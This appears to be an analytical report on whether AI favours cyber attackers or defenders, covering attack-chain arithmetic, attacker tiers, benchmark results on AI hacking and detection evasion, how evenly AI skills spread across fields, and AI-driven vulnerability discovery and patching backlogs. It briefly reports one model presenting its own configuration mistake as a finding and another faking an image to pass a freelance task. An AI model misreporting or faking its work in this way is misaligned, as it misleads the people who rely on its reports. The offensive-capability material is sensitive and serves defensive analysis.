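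*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models office work with retries. An AI carries out several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result, and the AI starts again if the result is bad. The expected number of tries is one divided by the product of the steps' chances of success. For the invented attacker, that number falls from about 130 to between four and five when the weak steps improve.

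When retries take little effort, it can make sense to give AI a step it does badly. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person would spend less time doing that step than getting it from the AI. Yet giving all three steps to the AI takes 15.6 units of the person's time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever is better at that step, because the person has only one result to check. They also find that better AI may save little time until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and that much of the saving then arrives at once. If attackers face similar choices, steady progress in AI could produce sudden changes in what they attempt.

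Attacks that rarely succeed can also be affordable. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports that one model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of its runs. At $3.81 a run, each success cost $224. For a challenge that involved moving through a network, each success cost $965.

This arithmetic assumes that a failed try costs only money. If each failure also has a 10% chance of alerting a defender, who then closes the path for good, the weak attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries falls from 0.54 to 0.07, while the improved attacker's chance within 10 tries falls from 0.92 to 0.73. If half of all failures alert the defender, the chances fall to 0.015 and 0.37. Detection hurts an attacker who relies on many tries much more than one who is competent at every step, so a higher skill floor helps an attacker most when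 the defender is watching.

Hutchins and colleagues thought that attackers who try repeatedly put themselves at a disadvantage, and concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders". Attackers reuse tools because replacing all of them is expensive. In one campaign they describe, the defenders blocked the delivery of the first attempt, in December, and discovered a previously unknown exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw. In March, the attackers got past some of the defenses by changing how they packaged and delivered their malicious file, but they used the same exploit again. By the third attempt, in June, the defenders had protections at every stage from the preparation of the file to the command channel.

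That conclusion holds only if defenders have analysts with time to study each failed attempt, which a two-person hospital team doesn't. It also depends on new attack tools being expensive, and AI may make them cheaper. A criminal who will take any victim can also give up on a hospital that notices the attack and try another.

In one version of Kremer's model, work goes through stages and someone checks it along the way. The best workers end up in the later stages, where a mistake wastes more. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas, and he painted the face and hands. Late mistakes also hurt an attacker more, because an intruder caught at the last stage has wasted all the earlier work and left defenders more evidence to study. AI that helps only with the opening steps is therefore less valuable to an attacker.

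### Which specialist steps have become cheaper

According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, attackers have traditionally been short of experts who can find software flaws, turn them into working exploits and repeatedly probe complex systems. Many organizations have relied on this shortage, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees faces little risk from expert intruders, however weak its defenses, because the experts have better targets. AI could end that protection by doing the scarce steps cheaply, even if a person still directed the rest of the attack.

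AI models have quickly become better at those steps. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the hardest self-contained tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that fall. At that point, they could carry out single steps well but still failed on long chains of steps, where they lost track of the network they were in and recovered badly from dead ends.

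People working with AI had the same trouble. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the trial, 157 people, half of them using chatbots from 2025, attempted three complete attack chains. Access to AI made little statistically significant difference to who finished, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical skills. It helped novices most with the first few questions, where help is least useful if they can't complete the later steps.

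AI agents soon made the later steps possible for amateurs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. An AI that does the steps itself evidently lets an amateur do far more than one that only gives advice.

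Later models have gone further, though not evenly. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company compared that OpenAI model with its predecessor.

| Average success in Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Complete multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

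Success on complete attacks more than doubled, although GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored high on attacking networks and exploiting flaws. Small improvements at each step could explain part of this, because they compound over a whole attack. If an attack has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, that rises to 60%. Better planning and recovery from mistakes probably explain some of the rest.

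AI models have hardly improved at avoiding detection. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, scored 54% on this in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Avoiding detection is now the weak step in an attack, and it also determines how many times an attacker can retry. Sperisen and colleagues' agents didn't need to avoid detection because nobody was defending the systems they attacked, and the researchers call for tests with active defenders. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

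An attacker can get further with the same AI model by paying for more computing power, which can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that required a mix of skills. Models did better when they could use more computing power during the attempt, with no sign of a plateau.

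### Which attackers gain most

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three groups in 2024. The top group is highly capable states. The middle group is other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organized criminals, who are skilled but have fewer resources. The bottom group has novice skills and includes opportunistic criminals, activists and less able hackers for hire.

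The skills these attackers lack matter more here than their goals. An amateur lacks most of the specialties that a long attack path requires. A criminal group may lack one or two, and a state team may lack none. Continuing the invented example, suppose each attacker can use an AI that has a 0.7 chance of succeeding at each step, and uses it only for steps where its own people have a lower chance.

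| Attacker | Chance at each of five steps | Whole path without AI | Whole path with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 0.95, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0077 | 0.23 |
| Group missing one specialist | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| State team | 0.95 at every step | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The amateur gains the most proportionally, with a chance of success thirty times higher. But the criminal group gains more in absolute terms, 33 percentage points compared with 22, because the AI strengthens its only weak step. Such a group also tends to have money, patience and experience of extortion, which an amateur lacks and AI doesn't directly supply. Per attacker, the group is probably the larger new danger, though amateurs could do more harm in total if there are enough of them.

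Criminals could already hire specialists for the skills they lacked, as fraud rings do. Kremer's model may explain why hiring helps amateurs so little. A specialist who raises the chance of success at one step from 0.3 to 0.95 is worth 81 times as much to a crew with a 0.9 chance at each of the other four steps as to an amateur with a 0.3 chance at each. The best specialists therefore end up working with other good ones. An AI subscription, by contrast, costs an amateur no more than it costs a skilled crew. Hiring is also risky because, as Lohn notes, hackers who sell their services have to let customers find them. Rented tools may bring AI's help to more attackers. ISMS.online, summarizing a 2025 NCSC assessment, reports that the agency expects criminals to sell AI-powered hacking services that help novices.

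Evidence from contests fits the idea that AI helps most where people have gaps. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a report from a company that runs hacking competitions, found that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. In the company's annual contest for business security teams, the number that solved every challenge, and so covered every specialty, rose from 2 in 2024 to 15 in 2026. The challenges changed from year to year, and the company sells training, so these figures are only suggestive. They also come from security staff, so defenders can presumably fill gaps the same way.

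Less is known about real attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), summarizes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Together, the users sought AI's help with every kind of goal from early research to final damage, and 67.3% used it to make offensive tools. These totals don't show whether the users were filling gaps in their skills or speeding up work they could already do.

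State teams gain little from a higher floor, but they can gain from a higher peak. If AI raised a state team's chance of success at each step from 0.95 to 0.99, its chance of completing the path would rise from 0.77 to 0.95. That matters to a team with one important target because, as Irregular notes, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or cause a political crisis. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC expects only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models before 2027, while everyone else adapts models already on the market.

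The argument from breadth relies on the assumption that defenders lack more of the specialties they need than attackers do. That is almost certainly true of a rural hospital facing a state team, but much less safe to assume when the hospital faces amateurs or criminal groups that lack some specialties themselves.

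## Does AI widen people's skills or deepen them?

General-purpose AI widens the hospital team's skills if it makes the team adequate at work it couldn't do before, such as securing an infusion pump, and deepens them if it mainly improves what the team already does well. Widening matters more in a breadth role because it improves the team's weakest skills. AI may fail to do this because the models are poor at the skills the team lacks, or because the team doesn't know how to use good help in an unfamiliar field.

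### High peaks and lower floors

The best models are now extraordinarily good at some areas of mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. It also reports that they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

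Models of this kind are much less dependable at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same brief. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

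That is very fast progress, but a role that needs breadth gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose the hospital gives an agent one job in each of five specialties and needs all five done to a professional's standard. If each job has a 41.3% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the agent completes all five 1.2% of the time. At July's rate of 15.8%, it would have done so 0.01% of the time. The success rate on single projects rose by a factor of 2.6, while the chance of completing all five rose by a factor of more than 100 but is still tiny.

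The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer. In July, models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which someone with the right skill can do quickly.

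The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI models can do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

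A score of 65% could overstate how much of the job the models did, since they may have met the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the other models. Someone who knew the field would have caught the mistake, but a novice might have published it. On the other hand, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could already do it, so the results leave out some of what models do well.

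Differences between broad fields look smaller than differences within them. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the two scores are comparable, the 6-point gap between fields is less than a third of the 20-point gap between the two older models. The spread within AI research is wider. Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

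A low score can also reflect how hard the test is. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of work at the limit of what models can do, covering 11 specialist fields including cybersecurity, biology and law. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was introduced in early November. A hospital rarely needs work of that difficulty. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) offers more relevant evidence on evenness, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model later that month, was bad at software engineering. The best model overall may therefore not be the best one for a particular gap.

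### Do scores in different fields rise together?

A model that does well in one field usually does well in others. Epoch AI measured how similarly different tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a positive correlation in all 28 pairings of eight tests.

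People show a similar pattern. Someone with a large vocabulary also tends to have a better memory, and the average correlation between tests of different abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*. Psychologists explain this with a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. For AI, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores.

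A common factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but a model can still be much better at some things than at others. Suppose three generations of a model score 40, 60 and 90 in email security, and 10, 20 and 30 in medical devices. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the gap between the two scores grows from 30 points in the oldest model to 60 in the newest. A hospital that chose the newest model might still get poor help with its pumps, even though the older models would be worse.

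The correlations also look stronger because the models were released years apart. Height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar problem with its own figures, which on one test cover models from 2019 to 2025. A 2025 model would outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Intelligence tests usually compare people with others of their own age, so the higher correlations for AI don't mean that models are more even in their abilities than people.

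Scores might rise together for two reasons. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent explanation because of a second, weaker component in the data that high-scoring Claude models shared. These models were good at acting as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched what people understood to be Anthropic's priorities.

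Whether ability is deep or contingent matters a great deal for obscure specialties. If it is deep, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also get better with a rare make of pump. If it is contingent, the model won't improve with the pump until a developer decides the right training data is worth collecting. Developers would presumably start with software flaws and network administration, since far more customers care about them. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work, which also suggests that a general score misses something that matters in practice.

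Nobody has measured evenness across most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Those 208 included 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but gaps this large would be hard to invent. If developers improve what they can measure, models may also be weakest at the work nobody has measured.

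General-purpose models don't seem to have lost depth by being broad. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained mainly on financial documents. It did better on financial tasks than GPT-3, a general-purpose model, but worse outside finance. GPT-4 then beat it on specialized financial tasks while remaining general. Hasan and colleagues still expect specialized systems to be better for high-stakes work in a single field, where accuracy matters most. Epoch AI likewise warns that a highly specialized model can have a low general score but be very capable in its own domain.

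### When people work outside their field

A capable model widens someone's skills only if that person can use it well in a field they don't know. The consulting firm BCG and scholars from Boston University and OpenAI studied this in a field experiment. BCG's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, concluded that workers with AI could approximate experts well enough to do tasks previously beyond their skills, but that AI was no substitute for a genuine expert. It thinks small and medium-sized businesses have much to gain because, like the rural hospital, they are often short of specialists. BCG advises companies on using AI and OpenAI sells it, so both had reason to welcome the result.

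Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, found a limit to such widening in an experiment with 78 workers at IG Group, a British financial technology company. IG's web analysts regularly write articles for the company's website. Its marketing specialists do related work but don't usually write such articles, and its data scientists and software developers do unrelated work. Participants first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools.

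Without AI, the web analysts planned much better articles than the other two groups. With AI, the three groups' plans did not differ statistically significantly, according to *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026; Bojinov was one of the researchers). In the writing task, AI brought the marketing specialists up to the analysts' level but not the data scientists and developers. Splitting the three groups by access to AI would make six subgroups averaging only 13 people each. A test that small could easily miss a real difference, so AI may not have closed the gap in planning.

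Interviews helped explain why the technical staff did badly. They edited the AI's drafts like technical documents, cutting text they took for "marketing spin", shortening articles that needed length to rank well in search results, and removing calls to action. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists knew what a good article looked like, so they could improve the drafts.

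So the problem was at least partly in how the technical staff used the model. Some might have done better by leaving the draft alone. The hospital's team faces the same danger if it rejects good security advice because it seems fussy. How far AI can extend the team's skills would depend on how close each specialty is to what its members already know. An experienced network administrator's knowledge is probably close to server security and further from medical pump design. Persuading nurses to report suspicious emails may be further still.

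Even people working in their own field can misjudge when to rely on AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants. The researchers gave 385 of them 18 tasks in developing a new product, which they expected GPT-4 to do well. The other 373 had to solve a business problem from interviews and quantitative data, a task the researchers picked because GPT-4 was bad at it. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

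| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| New product: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business problem: share with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the new product, consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster. On the business problem, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, but their answers scored higher for coherence, so a manager who judged by the writing would have preferred the worse advice. The introduction to prompting didn't prevent the mistakes and may have made them more common. Among consultants with AI, 60% of those who received the introduction answered correctly, compared with 71% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

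The paper calls this boundary a jagged frontier because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. These consultants were highly educated and doing familiar work. A hospital administrator who asks about an unfamiliar device is even less likely to notice that the model has crossed the boundary.

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports another trial, which compared generalists and specialists directly. Researchers studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. They randomly assigned some to use an AI assistant customized with the firm's own knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, the generalists, who combine work from different fields, had gained most in the number of projects they carried out, while the specialists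 had gained more as sources of knowledge for their colleagues.

This is the most direct evidence that AI helps people in breadth roles, and it is encouraging for the hospital. But a count of projects doesn't measure their quality. The generalists may have learned to do new kinds of work, or the assistant may only have saved them time on coordination. The specialists' gain also suggests that the firm still needed them, whereas a two-person hospital team has no in-house specialists to ask.

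Skill in using AI may matter more than prior knowledge when the new subject isn't too distant. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 university students, mostly in engineering, to study how language models work for three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. ChatGPT improved exam results on average. The ability to ask good questions and to filter and verify the answers predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who lacked this ability gained little or even did worse. These students shared a technical background, so they were more like IG's marketing specialists than its developers. Giving novices a map of the topics made their results less uneven, and a hospital association could do the same at little expense.

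### Assistants and agents help different people

In theory, who gains from AI depends on how much it can do alone. Ide and Talamas (2025) added AI to an economic model in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone more knowledgeable. In their model, AI that can only advise people helps the least knowledgeable most, while AI that can work autonomously helps the most knowledgeable.

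For example, suppose that problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A novice can solve those up to 0.3, an AI those up to 0.6, and an expert those up to 0.9. With the AI's advice, the novice can solve 60% of the problems instead of 30%, while the expert can solve still 90%.

If the AI works alone, it solves 60% of the problems and passes the hardest 40% to a person. The novice can't solve any of those, while the expert can solve three-quarters of them. An expert who attempts one problem an hour used to solve 0.9 an hour. Now the expert attempts only the problems the AI can't solve, so each hour of the expert's time covers 2.5 problems. The AI solves 1.5 of them and the expert 0.75, for a total of 2.25.

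The example assumes that the AI can identify the problems it can't solve. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the AI can give wrong answers that look right, so people have to check its answers and can do so only within their own expertise. They find that a firm that uses AI to assist junior workers can hire less skilled ones. A firm that uses AI to do junior workers' tasks wants fewer but more skilled workers, who can catch the AI's errors without sending everything to an expert. In both cases, using AI to replace or speed up the experts' advice lowers the skill that junior workers need.

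These models rank everyone on a single scale of knowledge, which doesn't quite fit roles that need breadth. On that scale, someone who is passable in five fields is a novice compared with a specialist in any one of them. AI advisers should therefore help the hospital's team a lot, provided its members can recognize bad advice. Autonomous agents should favor people who can check work in all five fields, and someone who knows a little of each may do that better than a specialist who knows only one. Lazear's founders are in a similar position when they judge applicants. Agents could therefore make broad but shallow knowledge more valuable, as long as it is enough to catch the errors.

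Hiring data fit the prediction that autonomous systems favor people with more expertise. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) studied 34.8 million job postings by US public companies. It estimated each company's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moved with the total use of agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which greatly expanded what agents could do, companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in postings over six months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior jobs. Exposure to general AI use had no significant effect once the paper accounted for agents.

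Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and seniority is only a rough guide to expertise. The study also doesn't distinguish generalists from specialists among the senior people. Freelance work offers weak evidence that AI use is associated with broader jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects involving AI combined tasks in new ways and covered a broadening mix of work. But clients may be asking for different projects, so the finding doesn't show that individual freelancers have become more versatile.

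### Do the old limits hold for agents?

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably solve the business problem that misled BCG's consultants. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall they found at IG to move as the technology improves. People there used AI to help with an article they had to finish themselves. An agent that does the whole job might remove the wall, because the person would no longer have to supply the missing skill.

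Hacking tests show this happening. Agents prompted without any real security knowledge completed the attack chains that people with chatbots had struggled to finish in the RAND trial. But those challenges had a clear test of success, so the user didn't need to judge whether the work was good.

Without such a test, AI can miss flaws in its own work, which is a newer kind of limit. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes difficult jobs that Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave to Fable 5.2. From a single prompt, it worked out how to turn a tiny keyboard with no public instructions into a game console. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with pages on 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors in it, but the course's first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within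 minutes of his pointing it out but never noticed one itself.

These examples come from one enthusiast, who chose them partly to impress readers, but Epoch's graders saw something similar under stricter conditions. Hong and colleagues report that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Hong found that models in the November test often settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work. The people at IG who couldn't tell good marketing from bad would not be much help to an agent with the same weakness.

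Asking a second AI to check the first helps only somewhat. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to discover that the picture didn't come from it. Critic agents improved the work when they sent it back for revision. They would be useful to a hospital, but their approval wouldn't prove that the job was done properly.

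### How broad and how even?

There is now good evidence that AI is competent across a broad range of work. One model can formalize a famous proof, reprogram a keyboard and produce a literature course, and the rise in the Remote Labor Index spans many kinds of freelance work. The evidence that AI is equally competent across that range is much weaker. Models at their best in mathematics perform far better than they do at their worst on commissioned work, and the largest gaps seem to be between defined and open-ended tasks within the same field. There is no good data for most occupations.

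The argument that AI favors breadth can hold even if AI is much better at some tasks than others. To help a hospital secure its pumps, AI only has to be better at the job than the two people who currently do it, even if it is worse at that than at mathematics. Work that would disappoint a paid professional may still be an improvement for a hospital that can't afford one, so AI probably raises the team's minimum skill level on most well-defined tasks. It is less likely to do so when the task is open-ended and no one on the team can tell whether the result is any good, whereas an attacker can often find out by trying it on the target.

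## Does finding software flaws with AI help defenders or attackers more?

Looking for software flaws is the kind of well-defined work that AI does best. If a model reports that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can check by opening the file. A better search tool helps both attackers and defenders, but they differ in how much work they have left after finding a flaw.

### From discovery to an installed fix

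For a defender, finding a flaw is the first of five steps. Someone then has to confirm that it's real and report it to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. The maintainers have to write and release a fix, or patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it, and can then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

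The attacker's two steps reward depth. One person who knows one program very well can do both, and a single good flaw may be enough. For defenders, confirming a flaw takes about the same expertise as finding it, and reporting it mostly takes time. Their last two steps reward breadth. Each affected program needs someone who understands it well enough to change it without breaking something else, and each organization has to keep track of everything it runs. Keeping everything up to date follows the weakest-link rule, so a hospital with dozens of products will usually have at least one out of date, even if lapses are rare.

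### What Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine. The search that found it and several dozen other problems took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

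The bigger change was in exploiting flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which would have helped defenders. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Anyone with access to the model could now use a depth of expertise that used to take years to acquire.

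Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and considered finding and exploiting flaws separately. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some skeptics had called the two models equal because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy for both models to show a gap. Only one of the tests deals explicitly with defense, so the index is little evidence of which side gains.

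Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

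Epoch thinks the clearer gains are fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious a flaw is. The second gain now looks doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 89% of 198 early reports. Maintainers are probably the better judges, since they know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

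People also disagree about where the skill came from. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it, and that it came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog essay, suggests that it came from explicit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and the essay's claim is a guess, but a model could get a lot of relevant practice from ordinary coding tasks without anyone explicitly training it to hack.

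If Anthropic is right, any developer whose model gets good enough at code will have a model that can find, exploit and patch flaws, whether or not the developer wanted all three. Developers have more choice if the essay is right, and could train for patching first. Whichever account is correct, Irregular's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed that the skill had spread to a second company within months.

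### Seven months of Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could search their own code for flaws before attackers had anything similar. In June the program added partners in more than 15 countries, including energy, water and healthcare organizations, according to Quartz (2026).

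The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated serious. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The article gives no matching figure for fixes.

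Partners that own their code seem able to fix it quickly. According to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies scanning their own code with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

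Open-source software is a harder case, because volunteers maintain much of it and outsiders report the flaws to them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May figures for reports and fixes, so they can be compared with later ones.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
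|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes.

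In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. And Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason is weaker now, because even if every fix in the November count went to a flaw reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still have no known fix more than five months later. Unannounced fixes may account for part of this, but the overload is probably real.

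Confirming flaws is slow too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. That 94% confirmation rate slightly overstates how useful the findings are, because Anthropic includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the same independent check, sometimes at their request, which leaves the checking to people who have even less time. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

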